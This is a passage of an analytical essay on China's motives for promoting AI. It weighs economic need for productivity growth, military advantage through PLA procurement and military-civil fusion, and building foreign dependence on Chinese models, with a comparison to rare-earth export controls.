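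A slightly fuller calculation includes capital. Economists commonly split growth into contributions from capital, labour and total factor productivity, weighting capital and labour by their shares of national income. This calculation assumes that each has a share of one half, that the capital stock grows by 5 percent a year and that the workforce shrinks by 1 percent. Capital then adds 2.5 percentage points to growth and labour subtracts 0.5, so total factor productivity has to supply the other 2.2 points of the 4.17 percent target. If total factor productivity keeps growing at 0.7 percent a year, growth falls about 1.5 points short. AI would fill a sixth of that gap on the low estimate and a little over half on the high one. If falling investment holds the growth of the capital stock to 4 percent, the gap widens to 2 points, and AI would fill only two fifths of it even on the high estimate.

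So AI alone probably won't deliver the target, but it doesn't have to in order to be worth paying for. A quarter of a percent of China's GDP is about 350 billion yuan ($49 billion), and the gain accumulates if it recurs each year. Both estimates may also be too low, because they predate the AI agents of 2026, which can carry out whole tasks.

Yicai's *AI Could Add Up to 0.5 Percentage Point to China's GDP Growth* (2026) gives a third figure that is easy to confuse with these two. It credits AI with 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points of growth in 2025 and 2026, though much of that comes from investment in AI and exports of AI-related products. A data centre counts towards GDP in the year a company builds it, even if nobody ever uses it, but only the use of AI can make up for missing workers over the long run.

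### New quality productive forces

Xi introduced the phrase "new quality productive forces" in September 2023. "Productive forces" is Marx's term for the labour, tools and knowledge a society uses to produce things. "New quality" forces raise output through advanced technology, whereas the old growth model relied on adding labour, land and capital. Trivium China reads the idea as a strategy for raising total factor productivity, and Chinese officials make the same connection. In April 2025 Xi said that the coming five-year plan must give these forces "a more prominent strategic position". The state planning agency's explanation of AI Plus then said that the programme could "reshape the path to improving total factor productivity".

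The officials responsible for growth described AI as an answer to the economy's actual weakness, which is good evidence for the economic explanation. Their measures of success are less convincing, because they track how much the favoured industries produce rather than how efficiently they produce it. Under the heading of new quality productive forces, the National Bureau of Statistics of China reported that high-tech manufacturing grew by 9.4 percent in 2025 and that output of service robots rose by 16.1 percent. A robot maker could raise these figures by following the old growth model, doubling its output with twice as much subsidised capital and becoming no more efficient.

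IMF staff estimated that subsidies, tax breaks, cheap credit and cheap land for priority sectors cost about 4 percent of GDP a year, and that they may have lowered GDP by about 2 percent by drawing resources into less productive uses. On the low estimate of its effect on growth, AI would take eight years to raise GDP by that much. Chinese officials told the IMF that its figure for the subsidies was too high.

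One of the five-year plan's indicators is also easier to meet than it appears. Officials want labour productivity to grow faster than GDP, according to the encyclopedia entry *15th Five-Year Plan*. Since GDP is the number of workers multiplied by output per worker, productivity will grow faster than GDP in any year when the number of workers falls.

### What AI Plus contains

The government first announced AI Plus in its work report of 2024, the annual statement of policy to the legislature, but it was the State Council's directive of August 2025 that gave the programme its content. As Trivium China describes it, the directive covers six areas:

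- **Science.** Large models for research, shared scientific data sets, and AI in major research facilities.
- **Industry, farming and services.** AI at every stage from design to customer service, along with crop breeding, farm drones, finance, law and logistics. The State Council also wants new companies that build their whole operation around AI.
- **Consumption.** Connected cars, AI phones, household robots and wearable devices, and better services in areas such as travel and care for the elderly.
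- **Daily life.** New ways of working with AI agents, changes to teaching, and wider use of AI in health care.
- **Government.** City planning, public procurement, environmental monitoring and public security.
- **International cooperation.** Open-source tools for other countries and help for poorer ones in building their own capacity.

A further set of measures supports all six, with money and rules for models, data, computing power, training and open-source software.

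The best-known targets concern AI agents and "intelligent terminals", which are phones, cars and other devices with AI built in. The United States Studies Centre reported that the State Council wants them to reach 70 percent penetration in key sectors by 2027. According to James Kynge, a researcher at the London think tank Chatham House, the new five-year plan aims for 90 percent across the six areas by 2030. AI is supposed to be in use throughout the economy and society by 2035. The figure of more than 80 percent that planning officials gave for key industries by December 2026 is already above the 2027 goal. The reason may be fast adoption, the lack of a fixed measure, or both.

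The State Council sets the direction and the planning agency interprets it, but Beijing leaves much of the execution to regions and institutions, which adapt the measures to their own "specific conditions". Schools at every level are to teach AI. The State Council encourages universities to give students degree credit for contributing to open-source projects, and it wants industrial firms to offer shares to the AI specialists they struggle to attract. It has also named wasteful investment as a risk to the programme and asks officials to assess state investments in AI more carefully.

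The state expects its own large companies in heavy industry to lead the adoption of AI, which is an odd choice because state-owned enterprises have been slow to digitise. In a 2022 survey cited by Trivium China, only 4.5 percent of executives at these enterprises said their digital transformation was meeting expectations, and 60 percent said it was still at an early stage. AI that schedules maintenance in a steel mill needs years of usable records about the machines. A mill that keeps those records on paper, or in five incompatible systems, has to fix that first, so the productivity gain comes later than one would expect from the penetration figure.

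The consumer part of AI Plus addresses a separate problem, weak household demand, which more efficient factories would not fix. The State Council hopes new products will lead people to buy. They may, but the IMF judged that existing subsidies for trading in old household goods mainly bring forward purchases people would have made later, and AI gadgets could easily have the same effect.

Trivium's analysts concluded that China is racing mainly against its own demographic and economic problems, with geopolitics only part of the picture. The directive largely supports this view. It covers housekeeping services and tourism, which a government interested only in power would seem to have little reason to include. Its passages on national security and policing are short, though their length may not reflect how much they matter to the leaders.

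### Adoption on paper and in practice

AI can relieve a shortage of workers only if firms use it for real work, and the evidence that they do is mixed. Kynge came back from a two-week trip in 2026 "almost stunned" by China's technological progress. He told the Chatham House audience that 67 percent of industrial enterprises in China had deployed AI agents. However, a count of enterprises shows little about how much each one relies on them, since a company with one agent sorting invoices could count the same as one whose production line depends on agents.

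The rush to adopt DeepSeek's models in early 2025 shows how far AI investment can diverge from economic need. A Chinese think tank reported that 72 provincial and city governments had "fully deployed" DeepSeek by early March. Many state buyers bought an "all-in-one machine", a server with the model already installed. In ChinAI's *Shallow, Narrow, and Slow*, Ding translated an investigation of this market by the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone. Its reporter asked industry insiders about repeat orders and found only one seller that had any, for two machines, both to a research institute. From April, enquiries fell from hundreds a day to little more than ten. In large hospitals the machines could not always serve enough people at once, while small hospitals often had computer systems too outdated to connect to them. Ding thinks the first buyers, mostly state firms and local governments, wanted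 to say they had adopted DeepSeek and cared little about the financial return.

This evidence is limited because it comes largely from people who sell one kind of machine, and it would not include firms that use a model over the internet. Models have also improved greatly since the spring of 2025. But the incentive Ding describes remains, and the AI Plus targets may have strengthened it, because local officials now have a percentage to report.

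Other observers also have doubts about China's AI adoption. The Wire China found that China's top AI models had fewer regular users than the leading American ones, though it conceded that diffusion is hard to measure because anyone can download and adapt an open model. In an October 2026 interview for the Hoover Institution's *The US-China AI Race*, Martin Chorzempa discussed why China may not be as far ahead in adoption as many assume. Scott Singer argues in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* that spreading AI throughout society could produce social unrest as well as huge growth.

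Weak adoption doesn't count against an economic motive, because governments often want growth and fail to get it. Weak adoption still suggests caution about the higher estimates of what AI will add to the economy, and it gives Beijing a reason to keep promoting AI.

### Jeffrey Ding and the spread of technology

An argument by Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes the economic and strategic explanations much harder to separate. Ding thinks it is a mistake to judge whether China or the United States is ahead in AI by comparing inventions, such as their best models and leading papers, as most people do. In his essay he classes AI as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that keeps improving, finds uses in a great many industries, and brings its full benefits only when those industries make further changes. Electricity, the standard example, did relatively little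 for factories until their owners rearranged the machines to take advantage of it.

Ding argues that national power depends less on who invents technologies of this kind than on who spreads them through the whole economy. His main case is the period from 1870 to 1914, when the United States overtook Britain. He credits the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through almost every branch of American manufacturing, which let the country sustain faster growth than Britain or Germany. The usual explanation instead credits new industries such as electricity and chemicals. In Ding's account, wide adoption raises productivity, which produces decades of faster growth and, in turn, the resources of a great power. He described the contest over AI as a "diffusion marathon" in a 2026 interview republished as *China vs. USA* (2026).

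Ding doubts that China will win the contest to spread AI through the economy. On an international index of access to information technology and its use, China ranked 83rd, 67 places behind the United States. In 2018 American firms were more than twice as likely as Chinese firms to use cloud computing, and a Chinese ministry estimated that the country was short of 5 million AI specialists. Much of this evidence is several years old, and AI agents may need less specialist help than earlier software did. Chinese consumers took up mobile payments very quickly, so China's weakness in adopting technology lies mainly in businesses. Ding also thinks central direction works badly for general-purpose technologies, because small firms in many industries have to find their own uses for them.

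If Ding is right about how nations rise, a leader who wants a richer China and a leader who wants a more powerful one should fund many of the same things, such as AI in mid-sized factories, regional hospitals and vocational colleges. An outsider who saw a clinic in Guizhou using AI to read X-rays could not tell which leader had paid for it. The leader who wanted power could even be more enthusiastic about civilian uses, because he would see them as the foundation of that power.

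This matters for understanding the Party because some of its thinkers hold a similar view of history. In 2018 Xi told a summit of large emerging economies that successive industrial revolutions had fundamentally changed human history. A commentary on the website of *Study Times*, a Central Party School publication, said that after the second industrial revolution the United States "seized the dominance of advanced productivity ...". A reader of that article would see rising productivity as part of the contest between great powers.

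The two leaders would still differ over how fast they wanted AI to spread abroad, because in Ding's theory a country gains power by growing faster than its rivals for a long time. AI Plus aims to spread AI within China, so it gives little sign of which of them is in charge.

### Do the leaders want growth only because it brings power?

David Lubin, an economist at Chatham House, told the same 2026 panel that Chinese economic policy is "a derivative or a subset of geopolitics". His best evidence is that private consumption was 40 percent of GDP in both 2005 and 2025, even though China's leaders have talked for twenty years about shifting the economy towards consumption. He thinks they put manufacturing, exports and global market share first because of how Xi sees China's place in the world, and that AI fits this priority because it would help China tighten its hold on manufacturing.

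The IMF's advice strengthens his case. Its staff recommended wider use of AI, so an adviser interested only in growth could support AI Plus. But they gave first priority to shifting the economy towards household spending. They calculated that doubling social spending in the more rural regions would raise consumption by 1.8 percent of GDP at an annual cost of 1 percent of GDP. A quarter of what the state spends on industrial policy would cover that cost. China's leaders have taken small steps in this direction but kept most of the industrial policy. That choice is puzzling if they want only growth. One plausible explanation is that they favour chips and machine tools because these add to China's power in a way that rural pensions do not.

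Another answer is that the leaders disagree with the IMF about economics. Chinese officials told IMF staff that household saving has deep causes, including culture and demography, and will respond slowly to policy. They also said that industrial policy nurtures young industries. They may be sincere about this even if they are wrong. Lubin's figures don't settle the matter, because his comparison starts in 2005, seven years before Xi came to power. Consumption was already that low under leaders with a much less confrontational foreign policy, so Xi's view of geopolitics cannot fully explain it.

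The growth target is evidence that China's government does not value growth only as a source of power. If it did, it would watch total output, which pays for fleets and satellites, and compare it with America's. The officials who calculated the 4.17 percent figure instead started from output per head and compared it with China's own level in 2020. Because they expected the population to fall, they needed less growth than the roughly 4.4 percent that a stable population would have required. Party analysts do also compare China with the United States, and the leaders' vision for 2035 lists economic strength alongside technological ability and national defence, according to a text carried by Our Today. But people who did not care about living standards would be unlikely to build a ten-year plan around income per head. Living standards may matter to them for political reasons, since the Party's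 authority rests partly on its economic record.

Policy towards AI companies has also changed with the state of the economy. After a crackdown on technology firms that began in 2020, China's leaders loosened restrictions between 2022 and early 2025 to boost growth, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). This suggests that growth mattered to them, although they were also trying to catch up with American AI at the time.

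The timing of China's AI goal weakens the purely economic explanation. The State Council set its goal of world leadership in AI in 2017, before housing investment peaked in 2020 and before the population began to shrink. Productivity growth had already slowed by then, so China's leaders had some economic reason to act, but most of the problems that now make AI look like a remedy came later. Economic need explains much better why they later pushed to put AI into farms, clinics and shops, and why they were in a hurry to do it by 2030. It does not explain why they wanted China to lead the world in AI when the country could have grown by adopting what others invented.

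## How far does the search for military advantage explain it?

Military rivalry can explain why the State Council set a goal of world leadership in its 2017 AI plan. An army five years behind its opponent may lose a war, while a factory that adopts a foreign invention five years late still gets much of the benefit. In the same plan, the council asked for AI of every kind to move quickly into national defence.

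China's armed forces were interested in AI before the national AI plan existed. In March 2016 AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Some months later the joint operations centre of the Central Military Commission, the body through which the Party commands the People's Liberation Army (PLA), published an article on the match, which concluded that AI had enormous potential in combat command. Go involves planning against an opponent, so officers could see its relevance to their work more easily than factory managers could.

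### What Gregory Allen heard in China

In *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, the American analyst Gregory Allen concluded that Xi and the leaders around him thought being at the forefront of AI was critical to both military and economic power. He did not rank the two, and he warned that any generalisation about so many people would oversimplify. Allen had travelled to China four times in the second half of 2018 and met diplomats, military researchers and company executives. Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) had already examined China's military AI strategy using open sources, and Allen could add what officials told him in private.

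Allen cited two speeches from a defence forum in Beijing that October. Major General Ding Xiangrong, a senior official of the Central Military Commission, said China would use a revolution in information and intelligent technology to narrow the gap with the world's leading armed forces. Zeng Yi, an executive at one of China's largest weapons makers, said that on future battlefields "there will be no people fighting", and predicted that lethal autonomous weapons would be commonplace by 2025. That date has passed, and people still fight on battlefields. Ding's speech is better evidence because he was describing his own institution's goals and wasn't selling weapons.

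Much of Allen's military argument rests on "leapfrog development", the idea that a country can skip a stage of technology, as many poor countries adopted mobile phones without first building landlines. Chinese strategists hoped to do this with weapons. They thought the United States had too much money and too many careers tied up in aircraft carriers and stealth aircraft to replace them quickly. China had less to protect and could threaten a carrier with cheap uncrewed submarines instead of building an equal fleet. Rudd used the same word in 2026 to describe Xi's hopes of overtaking the West.

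Later evidence supports the idea that China wanted new weapons better than the idea that it planned to skip a stage, because it has bought the older kinds too. The Pentagon's latest annual report on the PLA called the recent buildup "historic" (Noury, 2025, *China's military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says*). In December 2026, CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* reported a Washington consultancy's estimate that China now spends more each year on military equipment than the United States does. If China's leaders had been sure that AI would soon make conventional forces obsolete, they would probably have spent less on them.

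Allen's wider claim, that China's leaders link military and economic power, has held up well. In June 2024 Xi told scientists that they were fighting on the "front line and main battlefield of international competition", according to *Winning the Defining Contest* (Williams, 2025). He was urging them to tie their research more closely to industry, so he was talking at least partly about economic competition. *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, an early study by Jeffrey Ding for the Future of Humanity Institute, also treated both economic benefits and a possible military revolution as consequences of AI worth examining.

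### Intelligentized warfare

The PLA divides its modernization into three stages. Mechanization means modern ships, tanks and aircraft. Informatization connects them through networks and data. Intelligentization adds AI, which analyses the data and helps commanders act on it. According to *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), the PLA is now working on the last two together. It calls the result intelligentized warfare.

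PLA doctrine treats an opposing force as a system of sensors, communications, headquarters and weapons that depend on one another. If a few important links fail, the rest may be useless even though most of the ships and aircraft survive. The Pentagon thinks this theory, "system destruction warfare", is probably the main one guiding how the PLA would fight. The PLA's core operational concept, "multi-domain precision warfare", relies on AI to find the weak links in more data than human staff could read in time. The side that sees and decides faster has an advantage in such a war, so even a modest lead in AI could matter a great deal.

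Probasco and colleagues found that the PLA was asking suppliers for systems that would help commanders set objectives, allocate resources and coordinate different forces. Some would also gather news, social media posts and business data to predict unrest or political tension. Most large armies want such tools, but the PLA also hopes they will make up for weaknesses it sees in its own officers. This is risky, because an officer with poor judgement is also less likely to notice when the system is wrong.

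Other requests were for better intelligence, and many concerned American strengths. The PLA wanted to detect American vessels on and under the sea and to counter American space systems. In an earlier study, from 2021, CSET researchers found that the PLA regarded the United States as both a "strong enemy" and a role model for AI development. They also found military laboratories working on autonomous undersea vehicles, an area where the United States had long been ahead. The requests for better intelligence are good evidence of a strategic motive, at least within the PLA, because they would do nothing for economic growth.

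The war in Ukraine has increased interest in uncrewed systems. Analysts at the Jamestown Foundation describe a new Chinese drone, the Jiutian, that can release swarms of smaller ones. They also report that Chinese experts disagree about whether AI should be a core capability or a supplementary tool. Plans for intelligentized warfare are therefore less settled than the official vocabulary can make them sound.

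The PLA also uses commercial AI in cyber operations. Two committees of the US House of Representatives reported in November 2026 that it had run DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen in cyber training exercises, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026). The PLA has also looked to AI for more routine purposes, such as writing medical records and supporting doctors' decisions, and has explored using several Chinese models for software development on closed internal networks. Because it has hospitals and programmers, it can want AI for many of the same reasons as a civilian employer.

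### Military-civil fusion

China's state-owned defence companies have struggled to develop much of this technology, so the PLA looks for help from civilian firms and universities. Military-civil fusion is the policy of moving technology, people and money between the two sectors. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) describes its history. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping began an earlier policy with the opposite emphasis, encouraging defence factories to help the economy by making civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced fusion in 2007, and Xi made it a central part of his defence policy.

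Fusion should help the PLA find and adopt new technology by bringing civilian and military institutions closer together, and new suppliers should force the large state defence companies to compete. Beijing has reformed military purchasing to let more civilian companies bid. It also offers subsidies and tax incentives to firms that adapt their products for military use, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. A company that does well on a public contract may be invited to bid for secret ones, and military work can bring higher margins than the crowded civilian market.

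The PLA's behaviour suggests that it often can't simply take whatever a Chinese company makes, although foreign accounts of fusion sometimes imply that it can. It advertises for suppliers in public, in enough detail to show American analysts what it lacks, and it would have little need to do so if it had automatic access to civilian technology. McFaul and colleagues describe the results of Beijing's reforms over the past decade as mixed, and found it unclear whether fusion was responsible for the newer suppliers they identified. Officials now use the term less often in public, though the aims appear unchanged.

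Fusion doesn't separate the two motives cleanly either. Xi wants it to strengthen China's economy and technology as well as its armed forces.

### What the PLA buys

The most detailed public evidence about suppliers comes from a 2025 CSET study, for which McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. They found the notices with keyword searches and a language model that sorted the documents, and they checked a sample of the model's work by hand. They defined "AI-related" broadly, to include virtual reality, logistics and robotics as well as language and vision models.

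The contracts went to 1,560 organisations. McFaul and colleagues looked closely at the 338 that had won at least two, counting subsidiaries with their parent companies where they could. State-owned companies, above all China Electronics Technology Group, won the largest contracts, averaging about $747,000. Research institutions won 423 contracts, almost half of which went to the Chinese Academy of Sciences and seven universities with close military ties. Nearly three quarters of the 338 were "nontraditional vendors", companies that report no state ownership. They won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, but these averaged only about $170,000.

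Both sides of the argument about fusion can use these results. Newer companies do sell AI to the PLA, and two thirds of the nontraditional vendors started after 2010. But state-owned companies took about 63 percent of the known value that went to the 338 organisations, against 26 percent for the nontraditional vendors. Some of the nontraditional vendors are also not very independent. The most successful, iFlytek Digital, has close links to iFlytek, a speech-recognition company that has played a large part in state surveillance.

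The PLA published 1,249 award notices for AI between May and December 2024, about 20 percent more than the 1,039 it published in the same months of 2023. Their known value rose by 12.5 percent, to $183 million. This growth was steady, but smaller than one would expect if the army had suddenly concluded that AI would decide the next war.

Probasco and colleagues studied an earlier step in the process, using more than 9,000 requests for bids that the PLA issued during the same two years. Most of the requests on command and intelligence had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was trying out prototypes. The researchers found no requests for major weapons systems. The small budgets don't imply a lack of seriousness, since an army can learn a lot from cheap experiments, but they make it hard to tell which projects the PLA will eventually use in large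 numbers.

Neither study covers classified contracts, which probably include the most important ones. The contract study also lacks award notices from January to April 2023. Probasco and colleagues did not count requests by purpose, because many were vague or served several purposes, so their work doesn't show whether the PLA wants submarine detection more than cyber tools. Their reading of the requests is hard to check because the documents are no longer online and the researchers chose not to cite them individually.

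### What American officials conclude

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission published its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) on 18 November. Its technology chapters cover China's use of data as both "assets and ammunition" and its attempt to control every layer of AI, from chips to models. According to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), the commission made 30 recommendations, with AI, chips and data security among the main subjects. Congress created the commission to examine the security consequences of trade with China, so the commission has reason to look harder for military uses than for commercial ones.

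The commission's finding on chips is the most useful for judging the military explanation. According to 吳's (2026) summary on the Taiwanese site Newtalk, *算力缺口「相當大」！美國會年度報告*, the PLA still wants advanced Nvidia chips for intelligentized warfare because Huawei's and Cambricon's do not meet its needs. The commission called the shortfall in computing power considerable and attributed it mainly to American export controls. Procurement records from 2019 to 2025 show units linked to the PLA seeking Nvidia chips for cybersecurity, nuclear simulation and AI development. Northwestern Polytechnical University, one of the seven universities with close military ties, recently bought some of these chips and also rented computing power.

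These purchases confirm that the PLA wants powerful AI. They also fit poorly with the idea that Beijing built its civilian AI industry mainly for the military. Chinese technology companies own large numbers of Nvidia chips, and if the PLA had first claim on them, it would have less reason to seek its own through public tenders. But secret military computing centres may exist, and a unit that handles nuclear simulations would want its own machines even if it could use civilian ones.

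The report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China also has an annex on the developer Zhipu and the PLA's Cyberspace Force. According to the summary in *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns*, people linked to a military cyber-intelligence unit visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. What they discussed is unknown. The visits make military interest in Zhipu's models very likely, but they are weak evidence of why the state began supporting the company.

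### Small sums and doubtful officers

The AI contracts that CSET found are tiny compared with civilian investment in AI. Of the 2,857 notices, 2,090 included a price, and those came to $535.5 million over two years, or about $256,000 each. If the others cost the same on average, the total would be about $730 million, or $365 million a year. By comparison, CNAS reported in 2019 that at least two Chinese regional governments had each committed 100 billion yuan ($14.7 billion) to AI. The contracts are also a small share of China's military spending, which is several hundred billion dollars a year. If that spending is $300 billion, the contracts make up roughly 0.1 percent of it.

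Secret contracts could change this comparison only if they were very large. If they were worth twenty times as much as the public ones, they would total about $7.3 billion a year, and it would take two years of that to match what one of those regions had pledged. The PLA also develops some AI in its own laboratories, and its accounts may include a missile's guidance software only as part of the missile. The true figure is therefore certainly higher than CSET's, but nobody outside China knows by how much.

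Some Chinese military writers doubt that the technology is ready. The page for CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026) also introduces a review of dozens of Chinese journal articles on AI and war, in which experts complained about poor data and inadequately tested systems. The data problem is hard to fix because AI systems learn from examples, and the PLA, which has not fought a major war since 1979, has few records of modern combat. It can use exercises and simulations, but a system trained on a simulation also learns its designers' mistakes. An "AI commander" reportedly beat human players six to two in a 2018 war game described by the Jamestown Foundation, but that result doesn't show how well it would perform in combat.

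The PLA's lack of combat experience is a wider worry. Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) drew on interviews with military personnel from several countries to ask whether the PLA is ready for battle. Their title, *Peace Disease*, is a Chinese expression for what long years of peace can do to an army. But such weaknesses can strengthen a military motive. Generals who distrust their officers and have never tested their plans in battle may want AI all the more, even if they are the least able to judge whether it works.

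Another objection is that the United States does much the same. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Their combined ceiling of $800 million was higher than the known value of all the Chinese contracts in CSET's study. The term "nontraditional vendor" itself comes from a Pentagon advisory board that wanted more such companies to work on defence. Few people would conclude from this that American AI exists mainly to serve the armed forces, so the PLA's purchases from commercial developers can't prove that Chinese AI does.

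The comparison has limits, because American companies can refuse military work more easily. In 2018, after employees protested, Google decided not to renew a contract to analyse drone footage. A Chinese company that depends on state approval and state customers would find that much harder. Still, 3,789 organisations bid in the notices that McFaul and colleagues studied, so the PLA evidently has no shortage of willing suppliers.

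### Military use without a military budget

Supporters of the military explanation can reasonably reply that procurement spending understates how much the PLA gains from civilian AI. If a Chinese company spends $100 million training an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, a PLA unit could use it after buying a $200,000 server. Procurement records would show only the $200,000. They would also leave out what civilian companies spent training engineers and what it cost to build power stations for commercial data centres, even if the PLA later made use of both.

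Data can also move from civilian to military use. The Institute for Security and Development Policy's *Open by Design, Exposed by Default* argues that China increasingly treats data as a military resource, and that civilian data collected in peacetime has military value because the quality of data determines how well AI works. In a war, the state could also take over civilian equipment. *China & Taiwan Update, September 4, 2026* (Ha, 2026), from the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, says China is probably improving its ability to mobilise civilian resources for military purposes.

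So the small size of the contracts does not refute the military explanation. But if that explanation is compatible with any amount of military spending, spending cannot support it either. Armies also drive on civilian roads, but this does not prove that a government built the roads for tanks. Bridges much stronger than any lorry required would suggest that it did. For AI, the equivalent would be an expensive feature of civilian systems that only an army needs, such as data centres built to survive an attack. Preparations for mobilisation come closest to such evidence, but a government can prepare to requisition things it originally wanted for other reasons.

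The PLA can also benefit from models that China did not fund. In *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, Baptista (2026) reports that Chinese researchers have used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI for defence. But American companies could cut off access in a crisis, which gives Beijing a military reason to want Chinese models.

If China's leaders wanted AI mainly for war, they would have reason to stop Chinese companies from publishing their best models, because the armed forces of Taiwan, Japan and the United States can download them too. Beijing has generally allowed publication. For now this may do little harm to China's military position, because the American armed forces can buy stronger models at home. If Chinese models became clearly better than American ones and Beijing still let companies give them away, it would be hard to argue that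 military advantage was its main aim.

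## Does China want other countries to depend on its AI?

If Beijing wanted other countries to rely on Chinese AI, it would have a good reason to let companies give away their best models. Rudd's reading of "dual circulation" implies that Xi wants some kind of reliance. The main evidence for this view is Xi's 10 April 2020 speech to the Central Financial and Economic Affairs Commission, a senior Party body for economic policy.

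Two days after China lifted the lockdown of Wuhan, Xi (2020), in *Major Issues Concerning China's Strategies for Mid-to-Long-Term Economic and Social Development*, told the commission that the pandemic had exposed hidden risks in China's supply chains. He wanted at least one alternative source for every important product, so that China could supply itself in an emergency. He also wanted China to develop "assassin's mace" technologies (a Chinese expression for a weapon that can disable a stronger opponent) and extend its lead in high-speed rail, electric power equipment, new energy and communications equipment. He said China must "tighten international production chains' dependence on China" to gain a strong means of retaliation and deterrence. The Party journal *Qiushi* first made the speech public more than six months later, just after the leadership's autumn meeting, the South China Morning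 Post (SCMP) reported.

### Deterrence or leverage

Translators disagree about how Xi's sentence ends. In the English version published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, the deterrent is "based on artificially cutting off supply to foreigners", so China does the cutting off. Arcesati, in *Export controls*, an article for the Berlin research institute MERICS, used a version in which the deterrent is directed "against foreigners who would artificially cut off supply". The Chinese text supports Arcesati's version, because it names a cut-off by the foreign side as what China needs to counter, and a countermeasure normally responds to someone else's action.

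Several readers at the time took the sentence as defensive. CSET wrote in a note to its translation of Xi (2020) that Xi wanted other countries' dependence on Chinese technology to dissuade them from trade wars. Analysts quoted in SCMP's *China puts supply chain security at forefront* thought Beijing feared being "strangled" by American sanctions. *Qiushi* published the speech just as Washington was moving to cut China off from key exports, according to Bloomberg's *China’s Xi Wants to Diversify Supply Chains Amid U.S. Curbs*.

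Others read it as a plan for leverage. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chained to China* (2025) quotes the sentence as evidence that Beijing now openly seeks uncontestable dominance across global value chains. A witness before Canada's parliament called it "an explicitly stated strategy", according to a transcript on openparliament.ca.

The disagreement matters to foreign buyers. If Xi wants only to deter, a country that never cuts off China's supplies has little to fear, but if he wants leverage, even that country could face pressure over Taiwan, trade or anything else. The disagreement matters less for judging his motive, because both purposes are strategic. Both also require the same ability, since China can deter a cut-off only if it can do real harm in return, and it could also do that harm first. Arcesati judged China's export controls to be "mainly but not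 exclusively defensive".

The speech is weaker evidence about AI. Xi's list of industries did not include AI, and later in the speech he opposed turning supply chains into weapons. American officials have also read too much into his phrases before. A 2020 State Department report translated Xi as foreseeing a future in which China would "have the dominant position". An essay published by CSIS criticised that translation, since the original was a plain list of three things to win: "the initiative", "the advantage" and "the future". The 2020 speech shows that Xi sees other countries' dependence as useful, but it would take separate evidence to show whether he is seeking it through AI.

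### How dependence could build up

A country could come to depend on Chinese AI through a series of reasonable choices, without ever deciding to. Suppose a health ministry in a country without its own AI developers wants an assistant for its clinics. It downloads a Chinese open-weight model, which is free and runs on the ministry's own computers. The clinics like it and ask for a stronger one. Moonshot AI described its Kimi K3, released in July 2026, as the largest open model in the world. Few ministries own machines that could run it, so this one rents the service from a Chinese cloud company. Later it builds a data centre with the chips its supplier recommends. Its engineers take courses in China, its purchasing rules follow Chinese technical standards, and its patient records accumulate on the supplier's system.

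| Step | Who could cut off what | How easily the ministry could switch |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | The developer could stop publishing new versions, by choice or on government orders. The ministry's copy would still work. | Easily. It could keep its copy or adapt another developer's model, probably within weeks. |
| Cloud service | The cloud company could end access within hours. | Fairly easily if the model is open, because other companies can host it. Harder if the ministry has built its software around one company's tools. |
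| Chips | The chipmaker could stop sending new chips, spare parts and software updates. Installed chips would run on for some years. | Slowly and at great expense, since it would have to replace the hardware and adapt its software. |
| Technical standards | Almost nobody could withdraw a published standard, though a patent holder might refuse a licence. | Slowly, because equipment from elsewhere may not work with what it already has. |
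| Training | The Chinese government could cancel courses and recall advisers. The engineers would keep their skills. | Within months or a few years, as staff learned other tools. |
| Data | The company storing the records could block access to them. | Easily if the ministry kept usable copies, but it could not undo the exposure of private records. |

A free model gives China little hold over the ministry, but it may lead to purchases that give China more. If the best free models ran best on Chinese chips, for example, the ministry would have a reason to buy those chips. Chinese developers are moving in that direction. In June 2026 the delivery company Meituan released a trillion-parameter model that it had trained and run entirely on Chinese chips, according to People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026). But China is short of advanced chips, so for now it has few to sell abroad.

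Open weights make it easier to leave a Chinese cloud company. A ministry that runs Kimi K3 on a Chinese cloud could move the model to a French or Indian provider. A developer whose main aim was to make users dependent on it would keep the weights secret.

The Chinese government offers other countries help with nearly every step of adopting AI. In July 2026 the state planning agency and other departments issued an action plan that covers data, computing power, open-source development, applications and the training of digital talent, according to China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). That list could fit either a plan to create dependence or an entirely generous aid programme, because no country can use AI without data, computers and people who understand them.

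### The rare-earth comparison

China has already used other countries' dependence on its rare earths, a group of 17 metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets, lasers and many electronic parts. In 2010 a Chinese fishing boat and a Japanese coast guard ship collided near disputed islands, and Japan detained the Chinese captain. China then stopped rare-earth exports to Japan for a time, though it never officially called this a ban. Japan, which bought more than 90 percent of its rare-earth imports from China, released the captain. It then committed about $1.2 billion to foreign mines, stockpiles, recycling and substitutes. Fifteen years later, the USCC noted, Japan still depended on China for 60 percent.

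Beijing meanwhile made its own controls more effective. By 2016 it had cut the number of rare-earth producers from more than 100 to six, which made smuggling easier to stop, and in 2020 it passed an export control law. In April 2025, after new American tariffs, it required export licences for seven rare earths. In October it added five more and required foreign companies to seek Chinese permission to export products if Chinese rare earths accounted for more than 0.1 percent of their value. These measures also hurt industry in Europe, which was outside the dispute, according to the European Parliament's *China's rare-earth export restrictions* (2025).

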